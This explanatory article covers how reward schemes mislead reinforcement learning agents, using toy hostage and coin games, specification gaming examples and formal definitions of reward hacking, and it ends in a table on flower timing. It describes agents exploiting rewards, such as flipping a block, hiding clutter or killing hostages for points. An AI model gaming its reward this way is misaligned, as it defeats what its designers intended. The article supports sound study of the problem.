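# How point schemes misdirect learning agents: early rewards, delayed payoffs, penalties and sacrifice

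## Scores, rewards and intended behaviour: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent acts, receives a reward and acts again, without being shown the correct move, and over many attempts it shifts towards whatever behaviour earned higher rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) lists superhuman play at Go and the control of plasma in fusion reactors among the method's successes. Developers now also use it to teach language models mathematics and programming.

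A human designer still has to decide what earns points. This is hard when good play means spending before earning, waiting, or giving something up, and it can go wrong in two ways. With a deceptive reward, early or nearby points lead the agent elsewhere, and it never finds the play that scores best. In specification gaming, the agent finds that play, but it isn't what the designer wanted.

### How an agent learns from points

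Vault is an invented game in which the player walks through a few rooms on a grid, going one square up, down, left or right per move. There are ten coins, worth 2 points each. A banker takes 3 points from anyone who touches him and gives back 8 points twenty moves later. A trap takes away 4 points and ends the game. The last room holds a hostage, and reaching the hostage earns 5 points and also ends the game, since the two then walk out together. Otherwise, the game stops after 200 moves. The designer built Vault as a toy version of a rescue mission and wants the player to get the hostage out.

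An episode is one play of the game, from start to end. At each step the agent observes the state, which is everything about the situation that matters for the next move: where the player stands, which coins remain, how many moves are left, and whether the banker is holding any money. The agent then picks an action, here one of the four moves. The game returns a reward and a new state, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this policy.

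Rewards arrive one at a time, but the agent's task is to make their total large, and the usual total gives later rewards less weight. This total is the return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose a player three moves from the hostage picks up a coin, crosses an empty square and reaches the hostage, earning rewards of 2, 0 and 5. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) sets this sequence as an exercise with γ = 0.5. The return is 2 + 0.5·0 + 0.25·5 = 3.25.

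Suppose the same square offers a second route through two coins and then the trap, with rewards of 2, 2 and −4. Which route is better depends on γ.

| Discount factor γ | Return, coin then hostage (2, 0, 5) | Return, two coins then trap (2, 2, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 2.16 |

In the bottom row, the trap gives the higher return. The two returns are equal when 5γ² = 2γ − 4γ², which gives γ = 2/9 (about 0.22). At any positive value below that, an agent that walks into the trap is maximising the quantity its designer chose. Designers normally set γ close to 1, but even 0.99 reduces a payment twenty moves away by about 18%, which matters for the banker. They discount partly for mathematical convenience. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step of an endless game would add up to infinity, whereas with γ = 0.99 it adds up to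 100.

Many algorithms change a policy by comparing each episode's return with the average so far. At first the agent moves more or less at random. If its episodes from the square above have returned 2.6 on average, with γ at 0.5, the algorithm makes the moves in an episode that returns 3.25 slightly more probable and the moves in one that returns 2 slightly less probable. After millions of these adjustments, the policy can become very good. It has to stay somewhat random during training, or the agent would never try a new route. If every episode returned the same number, the algorithm would have no basis for changing the policy.

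### Score, reward and intention

It is easy to run three things together here, because in a game like Vault they tend to start out as one number.

The score is the tally on the screen. After the coin and the hostage it reads 7.

The reward is the number that the training program gives the agent at each step. The simplest choice is the change in the score, so a score that goes 0, 2, 2, 7 gives rewards of 2, 0 and 5. The designer could instead leave the coins out of the reward, or subtract a tenth of a point per move to discourage dawdling, and the score on the screen would still be 7. Even with the simplest choice, the agent maximises the return rather than the final score, and the table shows how much the two can differ.

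The intention is that the hostage gets out. It is not a number at all, and nobody may have written it down.

With a limit of 200 moves, there is time for everything, so the best-scoring play gathers the coins, uses the banker and then frees the hostage. Suppose the limit is cut to 60 moves, which leaves time for the coins or the hostage but not both. Collecting ten coins earns 20 points, while walking directly to the hostage, with one coin on the way, earns 7. The best-scoring play now leaves the hostage behind, even though the point values have not changed. Whether a point scheme is right depends on the rest of the game, which is one reason why reading through a list of point values is a poor way to check it.

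The same gap exists outside games. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot whose designer wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but rewards the robot for minimising visible clutter. The robot could earn that reward by pushing things under the table.

### Why researchers study this in games

In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) say that games are popular test beds because they are cheap, safe and fast to simulate, and because their rewards look well defined (gaining points is good, losing lives is bad). They also built several of the small games that Vault imitates, including one with bankers and one with hostages. Speed and safety matter because agents need a lot of practice, and no one would let a real robot walk into traps for as long as they need. When Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on some of these games for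 *"Superstition" in the Network*, each agent played for five million frames, which is about 56 hours of continuous play at 25 frames a second.

Games also let researchers compare very different programs on the same problem. A planning agent chooses its moves by simulating future play with a working copy of the rules, without having practised the game beforehand. Bontrager and colleagues tested six planning programs alongside trained agents, which had no such copy and acted from a policy shaped by past rewards. The planners had 40 milliseconds per move, too little to find the best action, so they too tended to favour points they could get soon.

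A game score is less clear than it seems, though, because designers of commercial games tune the points for players who already know roughly what the game is about. Anderson and colleagues mention *Super Mario Bros*, where a player who spends all their time collecting coins will probably run out of time. Most people treat the coins as a bonus and keep running to the right without being told. A learner that receives only the coin count has no information showing that the coins are a bonus.

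*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) set out to measure how much people rely on prior knowledge when they play a new game. The researchers gave forty people a simple platform game with no instructions and no running score, only a signal at the end. The players guessed that the robot had to reach the princess, and on average they finished in just under a minute, after about 3,000 key presses. A learning agent needed about four million actions. The researchers then replaced the game's pictures with meaningless ones but kept the layout and rules the same. A second group of forty people took twice as long as the first, while the agent took about as long as before.

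A larger game, with a key and a door, made the effect plainer. With the ordinary pictures people finished in 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all of them fetched the key first. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of 120 players got to the key before the door. With every visual clue about objects masked, the average rose to 20 minutes and the number of deaths from about 3 to 40. The people in that last version were in something like the position of an untrained agent, and they played like one. (Researchers who want a fairer race between people and machines sometimes strip out the pictures on purpose. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), the human players saw only coloured blocks, and learned only which keys worked and that they should figure out each game in order to play it well.)

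This background knowledge does not help people maximise points. Dubey and colleagues also built a game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards. Thirty people took reaching the princess to be the purpose of the game and headed straight for her, which ended it. A program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. In Vault, a newcomer with the same habit would go past the coins to the hostage, which would earn a mediocre score but achieve what the designer wanted.

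Dharna and colleagues collect cases which suggest that the gap between score and intended behaviour remains in agents built on large language models, even though these agents start with knowledge from training text full of hostages, princesses and locked doors. The cases also suggest that more capable models can make the old failures worse.

### Why designers do not simply reward the goal

If coins distract the agent from the hostage, the designer could give 5 points for the hostage and set every other reward to zero. The reward would then closely match the intention, but the agent might never receive it.

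Suppose the hostage is at the end of a corridor twelve moves long, and at each step one of the four moves is safe and the other three end in the trap. An agent moving at random gets through with probability (1/4)¹², or about once in 17 million episodes. Every other episode returns zero, whether the agent fails on the first step or the eleventh. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when all unsuccessful attempts have the same sum of rewards, the agent has nothing to guide its search before its first success. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that adding a little randomness to an otherwise fixed policy, the standard simple way to explore, is unlikely to help when the path is long and specific, and that the agent may settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing. Dubey and colleagues had this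 problem with their platform game, which gave a reward only at the end. One standard learning algorithm was still not close to solving it after ten million steps. The agent that did solve it received an extra reward for curiosity.

So designers add substitute rewards for things that usually happen on the way to the goal. *AlphaCNOT* (2026) explains this decision unusually openly. The task is to build a quantum circuit from as few gates (elementary operations) as possible, and the program succeeds when a certain matrix of zeros and ones has become the identity matrix. The natural reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but the paper rejects it as a starting point because an untrained model would have no chance of solving any early episode and the reward would stay constant. The designers instead based the reward on the number of entries in which the matrix still differs from the target. They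 warned that the agent might learn to reduce that number greedily at each step and end up no better than the simple rules of thumb it was meant to beat, so they mixed the two rewards.

How much a learner needs such help depends on how often it already succeeds. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generating model to produce clips in which a puzzle gets solved. Before this training, the model solved 66.1% of mazes but only 2.4% of puzzles in FlowFree, where the player joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that may not cross. When the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, the model's success rate on mazes rose to 72.9%, but its rate on FlowFree was still 2.4 to 2.5% after 1,000 training steps. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and nearly every FlowFree attempt had scored zero, so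 there was little to compare. Partial credit raised the FlowFree rate to 7.9% but made no real difference for mazes (72.2%).

The largest share of that partial credit, 0.35, went to leaving the given dots in place, and the smallest, 0.15, to drawing valid paths between them. These weights nearly reverse the priorities of a FlowFree player, whose task is to draw those paths. The partial credit still increased the number of puzzles solved, although 7.9% is a low rate.

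*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an added reward should make learning easier without changing the objective the agent ends up optimising. A reward meant to help can fail this condition. In the Atari game *Skiing*, the player has to steer between pairs of flags, and useful feedback comes late. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) therefore added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags, to draw the agent into the gap between them. The agent learned to ski into the gap and stop there, so the paper added another reward, for speed, to get it moving again.

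## Two ways a point scheme goes wrong: deceptive rewards and misspecified rewards

The skier that stopped between the flags may have failed in either of two ways. Stopping there may have earned the most points under the added reward, so the agent learned exactly what the reward encouraged. Or a fast run down the slope may have earned more, but the agent never found out because stopping already earned many points. A video of the skier would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to work out which behavior scores highest, then check whether the agent found it and whether the designer wants it.

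### Deceptive rewards

Anderson and colleagues define deceptive games as games in which the reward structure, or some other part of the design, leads an agent away from the globally optimal policy, the one with the highest return. In what they call a greed trap, an action earns a small early reward but puts a larger, later reward out of reach. The designer of such a game wants the highest-scoring play, but the agent fails to find it.

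The designers hid nothing from the planning agents, which could see the full state of the game and simulate its rules, even though the word "deceptive" suggests lying. Bontrager and colleagues also exclude outright lying. In their example, an agent playing a game learns to take an action that brings an early reward, and then seldom explores other actions.

Whether a point scheme is deceptive depends partly on the agent. Anderson and colleagues point out that an agent with unlimited computing power could examine every possible sequence of actions, so no arrangement of points would mislead it. Real agents take shortcuts, such as looking only a few moves ahead, or assuming that good plans resemble one another or that an object worth touching once will stay worth touching. A designer can build a point scheme that exploits any of these assumptions, and a more sophisticated agent may be more vulnerable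 because it makes more of them.

### Misspecified rewards and specification gaming

A reward is misspecified when it does not match the intended objective. The mismatch does the most damage when the highest-scoring behaviour is one the designer does not want, because a successful search then leads to that behaviour. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome. People usually call it reward hacking when the agent is trained on the reward it exploits.

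Their main example is a simulated robot arm with two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks was difficult, so the agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A fuller specification for the Lego task would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily leave out one of these conditions. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" to cover the training environment as well as the reward. For example, a simulated robot whose designer wanted it to walk hooked its legs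 together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wants. Someone who uses a game only to test learning algorithms may be pleased that the agent found a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues go further and say that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum, with no objective way to separate the good from the bad. At one end is the flipped block, which the designers did not want. At the other is Move 37, an unconventional move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move proved pivotal to winning, which was what AlphaGo's designers wanted.

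In a small game, one can often compute the best-scoring play. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which presents a classroom tool, does this for a grid with pits that the agent ought to avoid. Changing one line of the program attaches a positive reward to falling into a pit. With a pit reward of 5, an undertrained agent heads for the pits, although the best policy avoids them. The best policy changes only once the pit reward passes 7.774. With a reward of 20, an exact calculation shows that the best policy is to walk into the nearest pit, and the learning algorithm arrived at this policy in all ten runs. The agent seeks out pits in both versions, but more training would help only when the reward is 5.

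### When a proxy is hackable

The Lego example shows one misspecified reward. A more general question is when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question precise by comparing how two rewards rank policies. Write J₁(π) for the return that policy π earns on average under one reward, and J₂(π) for its average return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

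J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to the other raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Usually one reward is the proxy and the other is the true reward, which formally represents what the designer wants.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is 1 per clean room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms.

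| Policy | Proxy return (attic only) | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The pair is hackable because a robot that switches from the second row to the first gains a point of proxy reward but leaves the owner with one fewer clean room.

Leaving something out of the reward does not always make it hackable, however. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. Any choice that earns more proxy reward cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel that gain.

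That proxy is no longer safe once the robot may choose at random. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen gets a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. A second robot cleans the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing. It averages 1.8 on both rewards, so its proxy return is higher than the first robot's but its true return is lower.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens nearly everywhere. Over the set of all policies, random ones included, two rewards can be unhackable only in two uninteresting cases: one of them gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies in the same order. The proof uses the fact that an average return is a weighted sum,

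J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) counts how often the policy does so, with later occasions discounted. A different reward means different weights. Unless the two sets of weights amount to the same ranking, some small change in the counts raises one sum and lowers the other, and a policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that change. Looking only at policies that are nearly the best under the proxy, or nearly free of randomness, does not help, since both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction.

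For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues stated that some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs one more condition: the counts F for the policies on the list must not all lie on a single line. The simplest counterexample to the original statement is a list of two policies, because any proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

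Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies as evidence of hackability even when an agent is very unlikely to come across one of them. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could, in principle, solve climate change and earn no dishwashing reward for it. They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability does not indicate whether the trained policy is good, bad or disastrous.

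Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a definition in 2024 that comes closer to this last question. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that the definition requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under a reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition concerns the policy optimisation ends up with, while that of Skalse and colleagues concerns every pair of policies along the way.

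### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also do the wrong thing after training on a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else, as the designers intended. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

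In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward measured. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, since otherwise its failure is a lack of ability. "Goal" here describes only behaviour, so the agent need not represent a goal internally. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that Langosco and colleagues require low reward in the new situation but do not formally define what counts as low.

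An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how this differs from exploiting a loophole in the reward, which would earn the agent a high score. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert program that knew the order. The agent learned to follow its partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected more and more negative reward, even though it could observe those rewards as it went.

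A deceptive reward is different again, because the agent already falls short during training. The CoinRun agent reliably got the coin in training, and no change to the point values would have corrected its failure afterwards. Langosco and colleagues did find a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly enough that one could call the original levels misspecified, so the border between the terms is partly a matter of convention. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the problems can also occur together, since a designer may specify a goal imperfectly and the agent may then generalise badly as well.

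### Testing the definitions on SisterSaviour

SisterSaviour, a game built by Anderson and colleagues, is small enough to test these definitions on. A level contains three hostages and a hostile scorpion that chases the player. Attacking a hostage kills it and earns 2 points. Moving onto a hostage's square rescues it and earns 1 point. The scorpion is immune to attack until the player has rescued all three hostages, after which defeating it earns 14 points.

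Killing a hostage therefore earns one point more than rescuing one. A player who kills all three gets 6 points but cannot defeat the scorpion and loses. Rescuing all three earns only 3 points but lets the player earn 14 more, for a total of 17. Anderson (2020), in *General Video Game Playing using Ensemble Decision Systems*, adds that rescuing only one or two is not enough. Killing even one hostage thus gains the player one point but removes the chance to earn the additional 14.

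The original paper counts a run as successful if it reaches a score of 20, which it says means rescuing all the hostages and defeating the enemy. But the values it lists add up to only 17, and it does not explain the difference. In the later thesis, Anderson, who designed the game, gives the scorpion's value as 17 points, which would make the total exactly 20. The program may have used that value, but a 2019 paper again lists 14. The best-scoring play is the same with either value.

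Very few agents found it. Anderson and colleagues ran 36 planning agents ten times each, and only 14 of the 360 runs succeeded (about 4%), all from four agents. A second set of results, for 25 agents with twenty runs each, contains 32 successes in 500 runs (about 6%). The most successful agent in that set succeeded in 12 of its 20 runs. The second set seems to include runs from the first, so the two totals should not be added together.

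These agents could in principle have worked out that rescuing was worthwhile, but in the 40 milliseconds they had per move, their simulations usually did not reach the scorpion's points. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) tests this explanation more directly. A planner called OLETS, which simulated about five moves ahead, won SisterSaviour in 1 of 150 runs. The researchers then combined two copies of it. One copy assigned value to winning and points, the other to visiting unfamiliar parts of the level, and the program took whichever proposed move had the higher value. The combination won 59 of 150 runs with the same rules, the same points and no extra time per move.

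That is good evidence that the planner's problem was one of search, but weaker evidence that the combination accounted for the trade-off. A player rescues a hostage by walking onto its square, so an agent that favors new squares may rescue people more or less by accident. Exploration also hurt performance in another game, *Plaqueattack*, where the win rate fell from 96% to 30%.

Now suppose that the designer wants the hostages to live, and change a single number, the reward for killing one. If it is k points, killing all three earns 3k. Rescuing all three and defeating the scorpion still earns 17. Killing becomes the better play when 3k > 17, that is, when k is above 17/3, or about 5.7. (If the scorpion is worth 17, the limit is 20/3, or about 6.7.)

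| Points for killing a hostage | Score for killing all three | Score for rescuing all three and defeating the scorpion | Best-scoring play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 6 | 17 | Rescue |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | Rescue |
| 6 | 18 | 17 | Kill |
| 10 | 30 | 17 | Kill |

At 5 points the game is still deceptive. The misleading reward is larger than in the original, but an agent that searched thoroughly would rescue everyone. At 6 points the scheme is misspecified in the damaging sense, because a thorough search ends with three dead hostages. A short-sighted planner may kill the hostages in both versions, so an observer couldn't tell the two problems apart by watching it. More computing time would correct the planner at 5 points but not at 6. At 6 points, an agent that rescued all three hostages by mistake would serve the designer better than one that played perfectly for points.

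As with the trap in Vault, discounting can cause the same reversal without any change to the points. Suppose the points keep their original values, the player reaches the three hostages and then the scorpion at equal intervals, and each interval of delay multiplies a reward by x. Counting from the first hostage, killing the hostages returns 2 + 2x + 2x², while rescuing them returns 1 + x + x² + 14x³. The two returns are equal at x = 1/2, or a discount factor of about 0.933 per move if each interval lasts ten moves. Below that value, killing the hostages gives the higher return.

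SisterSaviour also shows that the two formal definitions of "hackable" can disagree. Suppose the true reward is the number of hostages rescued. A player who rescues one hostage and then loses has 1 point, while a player who kills all three has 6. The second player scores higher but rescues fewer people, so the score is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, even with its original values. By the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues (leaving aside the condition about correlation), whether the score is hackable depends on k. If the reference policy rescues one hostage, the original score is not hackable, because maximising it rescues three, but with k at 6 the score is hackable, because maximising it rescues none.

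### Why a better scorer may not behave better

It is natural to expect that an agent will behave more as intended once it gets better at scoring. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. With more training or computing power, the agent gets to the best-scoring play.
2. The best-scoring play is what the designer wants.
3. The agent goes on pursuing the same objective when it meets new situations.

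If all three hold, a sufficiently capable agent does what its designer intended.

In the original SisterSaviour, the designer does want the best-scoring play, but most of the planners never found it. The combined version of OLETS suggests that more capability would help, but only if it is the right kind. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language models trained on small grid games settled at once on whatever earned reward nearby. In a boat race, they never tried completing laps, the policy the paper describes as globally optimal. Models with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not explore more reliably than models with 1.5 billion. The paper attributes this to the models' initial competence, which let them read the grid well enough to go straight for the nearest reward and so gave them little occasion to try anything else. On this description,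 the boat race is a failure to find the best play, despite the word "hacking" in the paper's title.

With 6 points for each killing, the agent may well reach the best-scoring play, but nobody wants that play. Making the agent more capable makes this problem worse. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about slight misspecifications in general, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would have missed.

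In training, the CoinRun agent reached the best-scoring play, which was also the play its designers wanted. The mistake was assuming that the agent would keep going for the coin after the coin had moved.

Even when all three premises hold, they determine only what the agent eventually learns to do. Along the way, its behaviour can get worse while its score rises. An agent learning the original SisterSaviour might first rescue one hostage before it loses, for 1 point, then discover killing, for 6, and only much later rescue all three, for 17. In the middle stage it kills everyone it was supposed to save, and if training stops there, the designer is left with an agent that does this. Ruling out such a stage would require an unhackable score, which, when the agent can choose among all policies, means one that already ranks them as the designer would.

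## Small rewards now, larger rewards later: experiments with deceptive games

Anderson and colleagues built a set of small games to find out which kinds of reward mislead planning agents. One of them is SisterSaviour, where few planners discovered that rescuing hostages earns more points than killing them. Most of the others involve no moral choice. The player collects coins, flowers, butterflies or mints, and usually scores highest by leaving the easy points alone for a while.

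### The assumptions and the games built to break them

Anderson and colleagues designed each game to break one of three assumptions that agents rely on to save computation. A greed trap catches agents that look only a few moves ahead and assume that the nearest gains lead towards the largest total. In DeceptiCoins, the player starts between two paths that both lead to a winning square. Each gold coin is worth 1 point. One path has coins close to the start, while the other has more coins in total but further away. A wall closes behind the player, so the choice is final. The second level adds piranhas that chase the player and end the game on contact. In the third level, the player can head straight for the exit or gather a large number of coins first, but the piranhas will block the way out if the player collects too many.

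Two other games reward waiting. In Butterflies, the player wins by catching every butterfly, at 2 points each. A butterfly that touches a cocoon releases more butterflies, so a quick player wins with a low score. The player scores more by guarding one last cocoon, letting all the others open, and then catching the whole swarm. In Flower, a seed is worth nothing when it appears and gains value as it grows, up to 10 points. Whenever the player picks it, a new seed starts from zero.

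Agents also tend to assume that good plans resemble one another, so they try a few and then search for others similar to the best. Anderson and colleagues call the trap for agents that search this way a smoothness trap, and their example is the game DeceptiZelda. On the safe route, the player picks up a key (1 point) and leaves through a nearby door (1 point), which wins the game. The other route leads through a corridor of moving spiders to an exit worth 10 points. Most plans that enter the corridor end in death, so the best plan in the game resembles many that fail.

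Some invented numbers show how this misleads a search. Suppose that one random attempt in fifty gets through the corridor and earns 10 points, and that the rest earn nothing. The average attempt is then worth 0.2 points, against 2 for the safe door. An agent that spends its simulations on whichever route has the better average will soon stop simulating the corridor. Looking further ahead would not help much, because the agent's problem is that it samples too few of the plans that go that way. (A second level replaces the valuable exit with a hoard of coins, which the player must collect and carry back past the spiders.)

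The third assumption is that an object has the same effect every time, so an agent doesn't have to relearn what to do with each object it meets. WaferThinMints is a generality trap, a game that breaks this assumption. Each mint is worth 1 point, and the first nine are harmless, but the tenth kills the player. One version runs until a time limit, and in another the player can win by walking through an exit.

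### How 36 planning agents fared

Anderson and colleagues tested 36 programs from past competitions in general video game playing, where entrants play games they have never seen. They ran each program ten times on every level. For each level they defined a "rational path", usually reaching a minimum score, and counted the runs that achieved it.

| Level | What counted as the rational path | Successful runs out of 360 |
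|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Take the path with more coins | 116 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | Win with at least 5 points | 79 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | Win with at least 10 points | 138 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | Win with at least 10 points | 4 |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | Collect the coins past the spiders and get back to the exit | 13 |
| Butterflies | Win with more than 30 points | 158 |
| Flower | Score at least 30 points | 133 |
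| WaferThinMints, no exit | Eat nine mints and last until the time limit | 235 |
| WaferThinMints, with exit | Eat nine mints and leave | 48 |

No agent succeeded on all eleven levels (the nine above plus SisterSaviour and an investment game). IceLab, the best overall, succeeded at least once on eight of them, but never in DeceptiZelda. Three agents succeeded on DeceptiZelda's first level, four times in total. A simple depth-first search, which follows one line of play as far as it can before trying another, failed in all 110 of its runs.

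Some of the success criteria are stricter than others. An agent could score thirty points in Flower by collecting three full-grown flowers or more half-grown ones, so a successful run does not show that it waited for the best moment. The program Greedy Search finished 33rd overall but succeeded in nine of its ten games of Butterflies, while IceLab succeeded in two. Greedy Search may have been slow at catching butterflies, which gives them time to multiply. It also took the richer path every time on the first level of DeceptiCoins, the standard example of a greed trap, but failed every run on the other two levels.

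The type of trap also only loosely predicts which algorithms fail. Anderson and colleagues say that genetic algorithms, which improve plans by making small changes to the best ones so far, assume smoothness, so they should do badly in DeceptiZelda. In a second set of results, with twenty runs per agent, five genetic algorithms succeeded in 4 of 100 runs on the first level, while the twenty other agents succeeded in 6 of 400. These successes are too few to show that genetic algorithms are good at the game, but the result does not fit the prediction either.

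WaferThinMints gave clearer results. When there was no exit, most planners stopped at nine mints because simulating the tenth showed that it was fatal. Three otherwise capable agents nearly always failed, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that these agents built a simplified model of the game in which all mints are alike. One of the three, bladerunner, also failed all twenty of its runs in the second set of results. Another, SJA86, succeeded in only one of its first ten runs but in eight of twenty in the second set, so the explanation seems weaker for that agent.

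Adding an exit cut the number of successes from 235 to 48, and the number of agents that ever succeeded from 26 to 8, although the mints' values and effects did not change. According to Anderson and colleagues, most of the agents preferred winning at once to collecting more points. If a planner's evaluation ranks a win above any number of points, it is working as programmed when it leaves early, and calling the run a failure judges it by a different standard. It is similarly doubtful whether taking the safe door in DeceptiZelda's first level is a failure, because that door also wins the game.

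### Agents that learn from experience

Bontrager and colleagues trained their agents with Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a standard learning algorithm at the time. An A2C agent uses a neural network both to choose moves and to estimate how much reward will follow from the current situation. When a move turns out better than the estimate, the agent becomes more likely to choose it.

The researchers trained five agents per game on screen images alone, each from a different random start, for five million frames. They chose that length because agents in longer preliminary trials had usually settled into a fixed way of playing within the first two million. They then ran these agents and six planners about 150 times on each game. They had changed some of the games, so the scores below can't be compared with the 2018 counts. DeceptiCoins now came in three sizes, Flower had several seeds, and a waiter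 in WaferThinMints walked around putting down new mints at random.

| Agent | DeceptiCoins, small | DeceptiCoins, medium | DeceptiCoins, large | Flower | WaferThinMints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C (trained) | 5.0 | 3.79 | 2.0 | 228.86 | −6.21 |
| aStar | 3.36 | 3.54 | 1.33 | 604.99 | 1.92 |
| greedySearch | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.23 | 6.83 | −5.15 |
| sampleMCTS | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 392.73 | 5.73 |
| NovelTS | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 298.51 | 8.75 |
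| Return42 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 329.73 | −2.66 |
| YBCriber | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 300.73 | 5.2 |

In DeceptiCoins, the trained agents found the richer path on the small level, took several times longer to find it on the medium one, and settled for the poorer path on the large one. Every level offered the same choice between going left and going right, but on larger levels an agent had to make more correct moves before the richer path yielded more. A person sees a single decision, but the agent has to learn a long series of separate moves, and it starts right next to the easy coins. Videos of the large level showed agents wandering back and forth between the two paths early in training. They had apparently learned that coins were good and were trying to get all of them, but had not yet learned that taking the first easy coin would close off the other path.

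The low score in WaferThinMints comes from a penalty. In this version, losing deducts 20 points, so a player who eats nine mints and then a fatal tenth ends on −11 (if the last mint adds nothing). To average −6.21, an agent must lose at least 56% of its games, or 76% if it scores nine in all the others. An agent that never ate a mint would score zero. The best plan is to eat very few mints until the end and then eat up to a total of nine, because the waiter can trap a full player and force them to eat a tenth.

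The trained agents did the reverse. They hurried to the room with the first mints, ate them, and then mostly stayed there and avoided mints until the waiter trapped them. They had learned that mints become dangerous. Bontrager and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents judged the danger from the on-screen bar that shows how full the player is, or from their location and the number of mints around. Training had not fully converged in this game, so more of it might have raised the score.

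In Flower, the agents were clumsy at first, so the flowers had time to grow between visits. The agents' scores rose as they learned where the flowers were. Then they found an efficient circuit and ran it faster and faster, until they were picking flowers that had barely grown, and their scores dropped sharply. Their final score was 228.86, lower than every planner's except greedySearch's and far below aStar's 604.99. Bontrager and colleagues think the better planners were more likely to have been bad at collecting flowers, as the agents were at first, than to have worked out the value of waiting.

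### When to pick a flower

A small calculation shows why speed can lower the score. Anderson and colleagues give the value of a full-grown flower but not its growth rate, so both rates here are assumed. In the first case, growth speeds up: a flower is worth nothing for the first ten moves, then 1 point, rising to 3 after 20 moves, 6 after 30 and 10 after 40. In the second case, it gains a quarter of a point per move and also reaches 10 after 40. The table gives the total from one flower over 1,200 moves.

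| Moves between pickings | Number of pickings | Total if growth speeds up | Total if growth is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 150 | 0 | 300 |
| 10 | 120 | 120 | 300 |
| 20 | 60 | 180 | 300 |
| 30 | 40 | 240 | 300 |
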